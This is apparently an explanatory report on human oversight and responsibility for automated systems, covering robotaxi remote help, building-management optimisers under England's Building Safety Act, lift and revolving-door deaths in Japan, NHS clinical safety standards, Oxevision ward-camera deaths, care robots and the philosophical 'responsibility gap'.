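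An emergency simulation could measure how long the centre takes to answer as many requests as a blackout would cause. Geofencing, which keeps cars out of a defined area such as the streets around a fire, would reduce both the number of requests and the number of cars in the way. It has to work when mobile networks are overloaded, so the cars may need to store some of the rules on board.

Wansley's approach also offers a way round the companies' secrecy. An auditor could examine request rates and staffing under a confidentiality agreement and publish only whether the centre passed. The public would learn less than from the open figures Markey requested, but the auditor would also test the answers, which nobody can do from a published ratio.

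### Delivery robots, telecare and building control rooms

Koopman argues that most machines of this kind will sometimes need remote help. He asks what happens if the machine fails to request help, if it can't stay safe while waiting, and if the helper gives bad advice. The same questions apply to other remote services, but the answers differ.

Pavement delivery robots are the closest to robotaxis. A helper who wrongly confirms that a road is clear can send one into traffic, so the choice of default matters as much as it did in Austin. Stopping is usually safer for a small robot than for a car in a live lane, though not if it blocks the only ramp a wheelchair user can take. A sudden snowfall could immobilise a whole fleet, and the staffing calculation would then be the same as for robotaxis, with different numbers. The argument over driving licences matters less, except where the robots cross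 roads.

In a telecare centre, operators answer alarms from pendants and fall detectors in people's homes. Waiting is dangerous because someone may be lying on the floor, so software that pauses when it is uncertain doesn't help. A centre serving 10,000 homes, each sending one alarm a week that takes five minutes to handle, would keep about five operators busy on average. If a power cut made one home in ten send an alarm within the same hour, the centre would need about 83. To handle such a surge, it needs reserve staff, an agreement with another centre and a way to put the most urgent calls first. One advantage over Waymo's agents is that telecare operators can often ask the person whether they are hurt.

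Operators in a building control room may monitor lifts, doors and alarms at dozens of sites. A power cut can stop many lifts at once, so the operators face the same surge of related requests as in San Francisco. For someone in a stopped lift, how soon a technician can get there matters far more than a fraction of a second of latency, and a control room with plenty of operators may still have only two technicians on call.

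## Who oversees automation in buildings?

An operator in a building control room can usually change a heating timetable from a desk but cannot release a lift's brake. Engineers deliberately give equipment that protects lives its own sensors and controls, and different people have authority over it.

### Safety functions, ordinary control and optimisers

In a hypothetical twelve-storey block of 90 flats, the safety functions include the fire alarm, the lift's brake and the smoke control (vents and fans that clear smoke from the stairs and corridors). They act without human approval, and engineers design most of them so that a power cut leaves them in a safe state. For example, electricity holds the lift's brake open, and a spring clamps it shut when the current stops.

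The building management system runs the heating, ventilation and door entry from timetables and thermostats. The owner may add an optimiser, software that adjusts those timetables and temperature settings, usually to save energy. The owner hires a company, called the managing agent, to run the block from day to day.

| Part of the system | Who can override it | Who is on site at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
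| Safety functions | Firefighters, from panels and switches; specialist engineers, during maintenance | Nobody, until firefighters or an engineer arrive |
| Ordinary control | Managing agent and its contractor; residents, inside their own flats | Residents, with a contractor on call |
| Optimiser | Managing agent and the software's supplier | Nobody |

The managing agent's staff may watch the heating on a screen during the day, but at night it is fully automatic.

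When the fire alarm sounds, its control panel should stop the ordinary ventilation, send the lifts to the ground floor and unlock the exits, whatever the optimiser has scheduled. The separation between the fire panel and the optimiser is weakest where both control the same equipment. For example, a fan in the basement car park may clear exhaust fumes every day and smoke in a fire. If the optimiser has switched it off to save power, the fire panel must still be able to start it, and somebody has to test this again after every software update.

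The firefighters' override can also fail. When Grenfell Tower in London burned in June 2017, firefighters could not take control of the lifts.

### How Google's operators handed over the cooling

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built an optimiser for data centre cooling, which uses large amounts of energy. The software recommended settings and the operators decided whether to apply them, so a human was in the loop. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the software now controlled the cooling directly under the operators' supervision, which put the human on the loop.

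The earlier system's recommendations took too much of the operators' effort, according to Packt Hub. The newer system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. If an operator had to approve its actions each time, they would have to give 288 approvals a day, which would take more than nine and a half hours at two minutes each. Operators would probably stop examining the settings they approved.

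At each reading, neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The software picks the combination that should use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It sends the chosen actions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them again before carrying them out, according to ITWeb. ITOps Times counts eight safety mechanisms. For example, the software discards actions whose effects it cannot predict with enough confidence, and operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the site to the fixed rules that ran it before.

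The recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool*. Direct control began with a 12% improvement, which grew to about 30% over nine months as the software gained data. The sites and baselines may differ, so the lower figure does not prove that direct control saves less. Judging the quality of the supervision would require data that these figures don't provide, including how often operators took back control and whether they did so in time.

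The option to leave AI control is more useful in a data centre than in the block of flats. A data centre has operators on duty who are experts in its cooling, and a working set of rules to return to. In the block, the contractor who installed the optimiser may have deleted the old heating timetable, so switching the optimiser off on a January night could leave the building with no heating instructions. If the timetable is still there, it may not have been updated since the owner replaced the boilers.

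### What AI controls in buildings now

Language models are new to building management and so far control very little. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2023 and March 2026, of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. It rates none of the applications as ready for industry, three as close to ready and 63 as suitable only for research. Four studies reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained operation in a real building. Almost half concerned energy modelling, in which engineers simulate a building on a computer without controlling real equipment.

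One exception is Office-in-the-Loop, a system in which a model set heating and cooling targets in a real office using sensor readings, overhead heat maps of the room, and comments from the people working there. Their comments influenced the result but did not make them overseers. Someone who reports feeling cold is supplying data, and may not know what target the model has set or how to cancel it.

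Most automated optimisation still uses older techniques, such as model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the building to plan the next few hours, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Their routine use is also limited. Many buildings are decades old, have been refitted several times and have poor records, and Neubauer and colleagues note that connecting the software often takes more effort than the expected savings justify.

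The review supports trials of language models in supervised roles, such as answering technicians' questions from equipment manuals or clarifying the cryptic names that manufacturers give to sensors. Even this clerical work can have physical effects. If a model labels the sensor for air leaving a room as the one for air entering it, and nobody notices, the ordinary controller may later heat the room based on the wrong reading.

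Two of the reviewed studies show why such models are hard to supervise. In one, extra training raised a model's accuracy at diagnosing faults in air-handling units from 29.5% to nearly 100%, but chillers and other equipment needed separate training. An engineer who had seen only the first result might trust the model's advice on a chiller. In the other, a group of cooperating AI agents gave different recommendations when researchers reran the same workflow, so an engineer who checks one answer cannot assume the next will match. The first study used the older GPT-3.5, and current models may well diagnose faults better, but they would still need trials in occupied buildings. Neubauer and colleagues warn that tools have reached the market faster than evidence-based guidance.

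### Is an energy optimiser a safety matter?

When an optimiser fails in an ordinary office, it usually makes people uncomfortable. Its supplier can reasonably describe it as unrelated to safety, although under EU law that description would not determine whether it is a safety component. If the same software fails in a different building, it can injure people.

Hospitals put patients with infections such as tuberculosis in isolation rooms, where fans replace the air many times an hour. If the air mixes evenly, the share of airborne germs left after a patient leaves is:

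share remaining = e^(–air changes per hour × hours)

Ventilation at 12 air changes an hour removes 99% of airborne germs in 23 minutes, and at 6 changes an hour it takes 46 minutes. A fan's power varies roughly with the cube of the airflow, so halving the flow cuts the power to about an eighth. Software that minimises energy use will therefore favour the lower setting whenever a room seems empty. If cleaners still enter after 23 minutes, they breathe air with 10% of the germs left instead of 1%, although no fault is visible and the energy report shows good results.

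Automated heating can endanger frail people for a similar reason. Suppose an optimiser in a care home uses motion sensors to find unoccupied bedrooms and turns off their heating. A resident who lies still all night may not trigger the sensor. If the room starts at 21°C on a freezing night and loses heat at a typical rate, it could fall below 18°C, the minimum the World Health Organization recommends, in about four and a half hours. The sensor is most likely to miss the residents who move least, who are also the least able to fetch a blanket.

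British guidance recommends storing hot water at 60°C or more to control Legionella, the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. An optimiser that let the tank settle at 40°C would save energy but keep the water at a temperature where the bacteria grow well.

Human oversight is more likely to work here than with a moving robot, because a bedroom takes hours to become dangerously cold. An alarm at 18°C would give a night worker plenty of time to act. The alarm should use a separate thermometer from the optimiser's sensors. Somebody also has to be awake to hear it, and there is no guarantee of that in the block of flats.

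A useful test is to identify the most harmful command that the ordinary controller would accept from the optimiser. If the controller rejects any bedroom target below 20°C, and the optimiser cannot change that limit, the optimiser's errors matter much less. Google's local check on each action works on this principle. The safety case then depends on the limit, so the owner has to test it and decide who may change it.

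### The Building Safety Act after Grenfell

England's Building Safety Act 2022 was Parliament's main response to the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people. It gives a named party continuing duties in "higher-risk" buildings, which are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and contain at least two homes. Build UK's definition also includes hospitals and care homes of that height, but the regime covers them only during design and construction, not once they are occupied.

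The accountable person is whoever owns the shared parts of the building or has a legal duty to repair them. This is often an organisation, such as a council, a housing association or a company run by the flat owners. If a building has several accountable persons, one of them is the principal accountable person. Propertymark's *Higher-risk building reforms aim to make safety processes more proportionate* (2026) explains that a managing agent may arrange repairs and keep records without being accountable under the Act. An owner who delegates all the work therefore keeps the duty.

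Accountable persons must manage the risks of structural failure and the spread of fire. The principal accountable person must also write, and keep up to date, a safety case report that sets out those risks and the steps taken to control them. When the Building Safety Regulator tells them to, they apply for a building assessment certificate. *Building Assessment Certificates* (McGrory and Roshan, 2025) says the regulator's teams then assess the safety case report, the strategy for involving residents and the system for reporting dangerous occurrences. The certificate confirms only that the accountable persons were complying with their duties at the time of the assessment.

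Most applicants have failed. The figures below come from Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator rejects nearly 75% of cases in early figures*, a ministerial answer by Dixon (2025) in *Buildings*, and the regulator's reply to a freedom of information request, which the commercial supplier Brocade published.

| Total up to | Approved | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2025 | 45 | 125 | 74% |
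| 1 December 2025 | 166 | 448 | 73% |
| 19 May 2026 | 354 | 658 | 65% |

By May 2026 the regulator had decided 1,012 cases, or about 7% of the 13,699 registered buildings. It had originally aimed to assess about 40% by April 2026. It is unclear whether applications are improving. The totals imply that the regulator refused 53% of the cases it decided between December and May, but in July it reported a refusal rate of 66% for 2026.

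A refusal does not close a building or prove that it is dangerous, though at least five of the first 170 cases needed immediate action, according to Inside Housing. Many applicants showed that they had procedures but gave too little evidence that the procedures controlled the risk. Haddon-Cave criticised the same fault in the paperwork for military aircraft, but here a regulator read the documents and rejected them.

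Companies run by flat owners won approval in only 24 of 133 decisions. Lack of professional staff can't fully explain this, because local councils, which have such staff, won approval in only 36 of 182. The regulator does not compile its reasons for refusal or record which managing agent runs a building, so nobody can work out from its data how many refusals involved a faulty smoke vent or alarm, or whether professional agents produce better safety cases than volunteers.

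In July 2026 the regulator announced a new approach because assessments were taking twice as long as it had expected. For now it will call in new buildings for assessment only where necessary, and it plans to focus first on organisations with many buildings. The duties still apply in every building, but for some time no one outside the responsible organisation will read most safety case reports.

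### Which automated controls does the Act cover?

The Act's duties depend on the risk rather than the technology. They cover fire alarms, smoke vents and self-closing fire doors, because a failure in any of these could let fire or smoke spread. They should also cover an energy optimiser if it can send commands to a fan that clears smoke, but probably not one that can only turn down the radiators, even if the flats become cold. A lift matters to the safety case if firefighters or disabled residents depend on it during a fire, but other laws normally cover a worn lift brake.

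The regime can also leave people doing the work of a fire alarm. Most building work on a higher-risk block needs the regulator's approval in advance, and the exemption for emergencies generally covers repairs but not replacements. An owner whose fire alarm is beyond repair may have to apply for approval to replace it, and the assessment normally takes at least eight weeks. Until then, the block may need a "waking watch", with staff patrolling day and night for fire. If a patrol passes each floor every 20 minutes, a fire burns for an average of 10 minutes before anyone passes, and a fire behind a closed front door may take longer to notice. The government consulted until 3 September 2026 on letting owners do such urgent work first and seek approval afterwards.

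### The lift in Minato Ward

On 3 June 2006, Hirosuke Ichikawa, a 16-year-old, was leaving a lift on the twelfth floor of an apartment block in Minato Ward, Tokyo, when it started to rise with its doors open. It crushed him against the frame of the building. Rescuers took about an hour to free him, and he died in hospital.

The ward's public housing corporation, which ran the block, had received at least 18 reports of problems with the lift since December 2003, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *Teen dies in freak elevator accident* (2006). The corporation could call in engineers, but its officials could not judge a brake's condition from a list of complaints. Schindler Elevator had made the lift, and one of its managers had checked it in November 2004. By May 2006 a separate company, SEC Elevator, was responsible for maintenance.

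Police at first doubted they could build a case, because the lift itself had no defects. But in March 2009 they sent prosecutors their findings against employees of both companies. According to The Japan Times (2009), investigators alleged that Schindler had mishandled information about a similar accident and that SEC's checks were inadequate. Schindler's chairman told reporters that the company bore no criminal responsibility. The defendants who went on trial all came from the two lift companies, none from the housing corporation.

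The verdicts depended on when the brake began to wear abnormally. In 2015 the Tokyo District Court acquitted the Schindler manager because there was "no objective evidence" that the fault existed when he checked the lift, but it gave three SEC officials, including the chairman, suspended prison sentences (The Japan Times, 2015). The Tokyo High Court overturned those convictions in 2018. An SEC worker had checked the lift on 25 May 2006, nine days before the accident, and the judge found no evidence that the abnormal wear had begun by then (The Japan Times, 2018).

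Nearly twelve years after the death, the courts had acquitted the Schindler manager and all three SEC officials. An inspection shows a brake's condition only on the day it is done. If the wear starts the next day, the inspector has done nothing wrong, and if nobody can date the wear, a court can't tell whether the inspector carelessly missed it or it started after the inspection. A sensor that recorded the brake's condition continuously could have warned the maintenance firm and shown when the wear began.

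A separate device that stops a lift from moving while its doors are open would have protected passengers better than any record. Japan made such devices compulsory in new lifts in 2009 but did not require owners to add them to old ones. In 2012 a Schindler lift without one killed a 63-year-old hotel cleaner in Kanazawa when it rose as she was stepping in, according to The Japan Times (2012).

A Tokyo court did convict three people over another automatic machine, a large revolving door that killed a six-year-old boy at the Roppongi Hills complex in March 2004. The Japan Times' *Revolving door case convictions* reports that the district court gave two former officials of the building's owner suspended sentences of 10 months and sentenced a former director of the door's manufacturer to 14 months. The judge held that the owner's officials could have foreseen the accident. Prosecutors in that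 case did not have to prove when a hidden part had started to wear out.

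## Who oversees automated equipment in hospitals and social care?

In hospitals and social care, the person at risk from a machine may also be the one overseeing it. For example, many people with type 1 diabetes wear a pump that adjusts their insulin automatically, and for most of the day nobody else checks it.

### Who can stop the machine?

| Equipment | Usual overseer | What stopping achieves |
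|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot | Surgeon, at the table or a few metres away | The instruments halt, but the team must still finish the operation |
| Automatic insulin pump | The patient, or a parent watching on a phone | No new insulin flows, but earlier doses keep working for hours |
| Fall sensor or bedroom camera | Staff elsewhere in the building | Nothing useful, because only a visit helps |
| Lifting robot | Care worker within arm's reach | The movement ends, perhaps with the person half standing |
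| Delivery robot | Whoever is nearby, or a remote helper | The robot stands still, possibly in a doorway |
| Companion robot | The resident, with staff in the building | The robot goes quiet |

The surgeon operates the most common kind of surgical robot from a console, using hand controls to move the instruments. The robot steadies and scales down the surgeon's movements but makes none on its own, so there is little automation to oversee. Other robots mill bone for a joint replacement along a planned path. The surgeon approves the path beforehand (in the loop) and supervises the cutting (on the loop).

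An insulin pump works from a sensor under the skin that estimates glucose about every five minutes. With most current pumps the patient still has to enter each meal, so she is in the loop for mealtime doses and on the loop for the rest. While she sleeps, the pump is fully automatic unless an alarm wakes her. She knows what she has eaten, can often feel symptoms and never hands over to another shift. But very low glucose causes confusion and eventually unconsciousness, which can leave her unable to oversee the pump. Manufacturers therefore make the pump cut the insulin automatically when glucose falls. If the patient later develops dementia and moves into a care home, oversight passes to care workers who may never have seen such a pump.

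Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a care home where robots help residents to stand and adapt their pressure and speed to each person. One resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists. Tom is the first to know that something is wrong, so he should be able to stop the robot himself, as patients can with the breast X-ray robot MammoBot. However, the lawnmower might also make a voice command fail, and Tom couldn't reach a button on the wall while the robot was holding his arms.

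### England's two safety cases

England has two standards for managing the clinical risks of health IT systems. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that uses the system. They date from 2009, and the current versions, from 2018, also cover medical devices, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

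Each party keeps a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, the causes, the possible harm, the controls and the remaining risk. Each also writes a safety case report. A clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management, approves the report.

The log for a fall sensor might list the hazard "a resident falls and no alert reaches staff", with a failed wireless connection as a cause. The manufacturer could add a heartbeat signal like the medicine robot's, so that staff notice when the connection fails. But the manufacturer cannot make anyone check on the resident while the sensor is down, so it transfers that control to the care provider. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, which advises on health technology, says NHS organisations can request the manufacturer's report, including these transferred controls. If nobody at the hospital reads the report, nobody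 will tell staff to make the checks that the manufacturer's safety case relies on.

For some systems, a national group also reviews the hazard log and safety case before issuing an authority to release, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. For others, the final signature may come from an officer who works for the organisation that wants to deploy the system.

According to the national review, health and care bodies still only have to "have regard" to the present versions of the standards, meaning that they must take them into account. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* nevertheless calls the standards "legally required". Parliament has since made stronger rules possible. The underlying law has contained a duty to comply with such standards since July 2025, and since February 2026 it has been able to bind IT suppliers too. NHS England expects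 future revisions to use these powers.

Compliance with the standards appears to be inconsistent. In January 2025 a council of clinical safety officers warned that organisations' past failure to comply could put patients at risk, according to a Digital Health report relayed by Mediformatica. NHS England then held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory, and they consistently called current enforcement insufficient. They also identified gaps in how the standards cover AI and the monitoring of systems already in use. This evidence reflects the judgement of people who work with the standards and does not include a count of missing safety cases. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, and NHS England plans to publish a response before it revises the standards.

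### A care home without a safety officer

DCB0160 covers social care providers, and NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* lists DCB0129 among the standards for adult social care. But a residential home without nurses may not employ anyone who could serve as a clinical safety officer.

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and social care in England, can still act against a care home that provides unsafe care or unsuitable equipment. If a hoist lifts people, workplace law normally requires a competent person to examine it every six months. This examination would find a frayed strap, but it is unlikely to show how a lifting robot's software reacts to a lawnmower.

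CQC's *Brief guide* for inspectors on contactless monitoring covers only mental health inpatient settings, as do NHS England's principles for digital technology on wards. Care homes that install the same cameras or other sensors in bedrooms have no equivalent document written for them.

Several small homes could share an officer, or a council could employ one for all the homes it funds. The advice service describes the right to request the manufacturer's safety case as belonging to NHS organisations, so a private home should write that right into its purchase contract.

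### Oxevision: the alert and the visit

Oxevision is a monitoring system for mental health wards, made by LIO (formerly Oxehealth). Infrared cameras in patients' bedrooms track the pulse by detecting "micro-blushes" of the skin, according to the BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*. The system can also measure breathing through a duvet and alert staff to unusual activity, such as a long stay in the bathroom. LIO has said half of England's mental health trusts use it.

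The system relies on staff to act on its alerts, and the most dangerous outcome is that they do nothing. Trusts therefore introduced it to supplement regular in-person checks by staff. North East London's trust called it a "safety net" between those checks.

Some staff used the Oxevision monitoring system as a replacement for face-to-face observation. Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?* identified four deaths involving the system. Morgan-Rose Hart, who had just turned 18, died in July 2022 at a unit in Essex. Oxevision raised an alert because she had been in the bathroom for more than three minutes. The procedure required someone to check on her in person, but staff reset the alert and nobody saw her for 50 minutes. The coroner was concerned that some staff may have used the system in place of in-person checks. The jury concluded that she died by misadventure, contributed to by neglect.

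Michael Nolan had died two days earlier in Basildon, also under the care of the Essex trust. The jury at his inquest found that staff training on Oxevision was inadequate. In March 2023 a patient died at St Charles hospital in London after staff relied on the system while it was switched off. The hospital's trust dismissed three people.

The fourth patient to die was Sophie Alderman, aged 27, in August 2022. In the months before, she complained about the camera in her room, which she believed the government had hacked. Her mother told the Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into deaths under Essex mental health services, that the monitoring contributed to her daughter's paranoia, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*. Monitoring meant to keep patients safe can itself harm a patient with such beliefs.

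In another Essex case, an inquest heard that the alert for a 16-year-old girl's room was muted. She was supposed to have one-to-one care but was alone for 28 minutes.

Lionel Tarassenko, the Oxford engineer who founded the company, says there is no evidence that "appropriate use" of Oxevision contributed to any death. The inquest findings are consistent with this, since they concern alerts that staff reset and checks they missed. But a safety case has to cover how tired staff on a busy ward will probably use the system. Some will clear an alert without visiting the room if they can do it from a screen. A reset button at the bedroom door would at least require them to walk there.

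North East London's trust had considered this hazard before any of the four deaths. Its safety case report of June 2021, described in the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026), listed among other risks that a patient's location or activity would pose a danger and the user would not act. The trust rated this risk acceptable and concluded that there were "no high-level risks identified".

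That report covered a pilot in a seclusion suite, where staff isolate a disturbed patient and must keep someone close by. Between March 2023 and mid-2024 the trust extended the system to bedrooms on 13 more wards, where a nurse may be at the other end of a corridor. In July 2025 the trust's own review found significant safety concerns and too little evidence that the system achieved its aims, and it recommended ending all use in bedrooms.

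### Does room monitoring work?

LIO's head of patient safety told the inquiry that the system had supported staff in 1,774 incidents in which patients could have come to serious harm. That figure does not show how many of those patients staff would have reached in time without the system, and it leaves out the cases in which nobody answered.

Two Oxford statisticians, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, reviewed 45 papers on Oxevision and gave evidence to the Lampard Inquiry (2026) in July. They explained that studies comparing a ward before and after installation are weak, because staffing or treatment may change at the same time. A comparison with similar wards would be more informative. They accepted that the camera can match measurements taken by staff, but only if the patient keeps still and enough skin is visible. Tattoos can interfere, and the evidence covers a limited range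 of skin tones. Edwards, in *Mental health services in Essex*, quotes their conclusion that the research gives "only limited and cautious support" to the technology.

The company's lawyer pointed out that randomised trials are difficult on mental health wards, and that it would be unethical to withhold a treatment known to work. Donnelly replied that the situation is different when the benefit is still uncertain. The lawyer also noted that companies often fund clinical research. Donnelly agreed, but said such studies often have safeguards, such as an independent board to monitor the data. An earlier national review covered nine Oxevision studies, eight of which declared conflicts of interest connected with the company.

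North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare Trust's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient care* (2025) reports a pilot on an older people's ward and a six-bed intensive care unit. After six months, staff were positive about physical health monitoring and said patients slept better. Better sleep is plausible because a nurse who can check a patient's breathing on a screen need not open the door at night. Donnelly accepted this possible benefit but added that patients who go longer without seeing anyone might feel that nobody is monitoring them properly. Researchers who count fewer observation hours as a saving therefore also need to assess how patients are affected by the loss of contact.

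### Consent

In spring 2026 the health service ombudsman partly upheld a complaint against the Essex trust by a patient known as Miss B. Williamson (2026), in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*, reports that staff had not sought her consent to Oxevision and had not turned the camera off when she asked. The trust had to pay her £925. Stop Oxevision, a campaign group citing the trust's board minutes, says in *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) that the trust considered pausing the system but kept it with new controls.

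Other trusts follow different rules:

| Trust | Where it uses Oxevision | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Essex Partnership | Inpatient bedrooms | Off unless the patient agrees |
| Oxford Health | 25 of 26 mental health wards | Off unless the patient agrees, but clinicians can decide for someone who lacks capacity |
| North East London | Seclusion rooms and suites where police bring people in crisis | On by default |
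| East London | Seclusion areas on 13 wards | Not always sought; opting out needs clinicians' agreement |
| South London and Maudsley | Nowhere since 2022 | Not sought while in use |

East London's trust argues that patients in seclusion are often too unwell to discuss consent, and that waiting for it could delay safety monitoring. The difficulty is real, but as a result the patients with the least power to object are the most likely to be monitored by camera without their consent.

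NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* require staff to seek consent from any patient who has the capacity to give it. If a patient lacks capacity, staff must ask someone who has legal authority to decide for the patient, or follow a formal best-interests process. Trusts must never use a technology as a "blanket approach" for a whole ward, or to compensate for low staffing. If strong evidence is lacking, they should run an independently evaluated trial before a full rollout. Leaving cameras on by default in every seclusion room is hard to reconcile with the rule against blanket use.

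The Information Commissioner's Office is investigating the company behind Oxevision. On 20 October 2026, lawyers for bereaved families asked the Lampard Inquiry to recommend suspending the system across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*. Earlier that month, the inquiry's chair had said she would make interim recommendations if she found issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety", as Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) reports.

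### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that a clinician could absorb liability for an AI system's errors, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Tom Lawton, who leads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, listed being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests. His co-authors include the safety researchers Ibrahim Habli and Zoe Porter.

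In one example, software reads a diabetic patient's records and recommends starting insulin. The doctor can accept the recommendation or make her own decision. She may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may lead her to doubt her own sound judgement. NHS guidance still requires a professional to make the final decision and warns that they may be held legally accountable for it.

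A patient who suffers harm will usually find it easier to prove that the doctor was careless than that the software was defective. The hospital normally pays the compensation, but if the claim is based on its liability for the doctor's mistake, it succeeds only if the doctor is found to be at fault. The doctor may also suffer depression or anxiety after such an incident. Clinicians often cope by learning from what went wrong, which is difficult if nobody can explain why the software failed. Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to switch the software off instead.

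The opposing view is that clinicians make the decision and should answer for it. A speaker quoted by The Hospitalist says they are "still liable for making a bad decision, even if AI is driving that". This is persuasive for the diabetes example, because the doctor can examine the patient, order another blood test and ask a colleague, and she rarely has to decide within minutes. If the software's advice excused her, she would have less reason to check it.

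Lawton and colleagues accept part of this reply. They think clinicians should be comfortable with liability where they have "genuine understanding and agency", and want designers to provide both. For example, the software could predict the patient's blood sugar and risk of a heart attack under each treatment without recommending one, leaving the doctor and patient to decide together. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much discretion a particular design leaves the clinician. A doctor who has 15 minutes with the patient in front of her has much more discretion than a nurse who must accept or reject a pump's proposed dose while another patient is calling.

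### Care workers covering many residents

A care worker on a night shift has even less discretion. Suppose she looks after 20 residents, each with a bed sensor that sends three alerts a night, and each alert takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take five hours of a ten-hour shift. About half the alerts would arrive while she was already answering another one, even if she had no other work, such as washing residents or helping them to the toilet. She cannot ask a colleague for a second opinion if she is alone on the floor, and she probably has no authority to switch off a sensor that keeps giving false alarms.

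The home's procedure may still require her to answer every alert promptly and in person. If a resident falls during an alert she missed, the log will record the alert and her failure to respond, but it may not show that she was in another bedroom.

The care worker is unlikely to pay compensation herself, because an injured resident would normally sue her employer. She is more likely to lose her job. Care workers in England have no professional register like the one for nurses, so she has no professional regulator's standards to cite when refusing an unsafe workload. The term "liability sink" fits her less well than it fits a doctor, because she mostly absorbs blame.

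A care provider can reduce this risk by counting the alerts on each shift before deciding how many people to employ. It can also have the system record which alerts overlapped. That record would help a worker explain a late response and show the manager when the staffing in the safety case no longer matches the workload.

### Do care robots reduce the work?

Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoid robots carry coffee and laundry, leaving staff free to talk to residents. Field studies of today's much simpler machines give mixed evidence on whether they free up staff time in this way.

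Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, analysed a 2017 survey of about 860 Japanese nursing homes. They used regional differences in subsidies to isolate the robots' effect, because homes that buy robots may differ from others in many ways. Robots led homes to employ more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and made it easier to keep staff. The monthly pay of regular nurses fell, which the economists interpret as a sign of a lighter burden. The results do not show that a lifting robot saves labour, because the survey did not measure working time and counted monitoring equipment as well as lifting aids as robots.

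For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright watched staff at a Japanese nursing home try three robots over several months. Care workers stopped using Hug, a lifting robot, after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Pepper, a humanoid that led exercise sessions, needed a care worker beside it to copy its movements and encourage the residents. Staff also had to monitor how residents used Paro, a robotic seal. Overall, the robots added to the staff's work. Wright studied only one home, but he could see tasks that a survey would miss.

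A lifting robot can reduce the strain on workers' backs but take up more of their time. Suppose two people take two minutes to lift a resident by hand, which is four minutes of labour. If one person needs three minutes to fetch the robot and four to use it, the lift takes seven minutes of labour. A home that cut its night staff because it expected the robot to save time would then have too few people to answer alarms.

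Companion robots have had larger trials, though mostly to study their effect on residents. Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested Paro, a robotic seal, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities for ten weeks. Some residents received the working robot, others the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest their usual care. Residents engaged more with the working seal than with the inactive one. However, agitation measured by a standard questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups, so the trial gives care homes little reason to expect Paro to calm residents or reduce staff workload.

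## Is there a gap in which nobody is responsible?

In Porter's imagined care home, a lifting robot injures Tom because he expresses himself unusually while a lawnmower is running outside. Perhaps nobody is to blame, because the engineers had little reason to test that combination and the care worker may have had no time to stop the robot.

### Matthias's argument

The programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines will cause more and more harms of this kind. His reasoning has five premises:

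1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose a different action.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer controls the design. The operating manual then passes control to the operator by explaining what the machine will do.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, and nobody can read what it has learned from the numbers in its neural network. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict what it will do.
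4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it acts too fast or has information they lack.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

He concludes that nobody has enough control over some of these machines' actions to be fairly responsible for them.

In Matthias's example of the ordinary case, people who burn down their house while using a candle properly are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. He then imagines a robot dog that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, and runs into a child. Nobody programmed the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. The manufacturer cannot promise to remove all such mistakes, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Proving that the machine performs well on average does not establish who is responsible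 for one injury.

This argument is strongest for a machine that keeps learning after its sale and then fails in a way that nobody had reason to consider. It is weaker for a person detector that stopped learning before sale. Its developers can measure how often it misses people on the floor, even though they can't predict which resident it will miss on which night. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, accepting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without proper warnings about their dangers.

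### Many hands, and several kinds of gap

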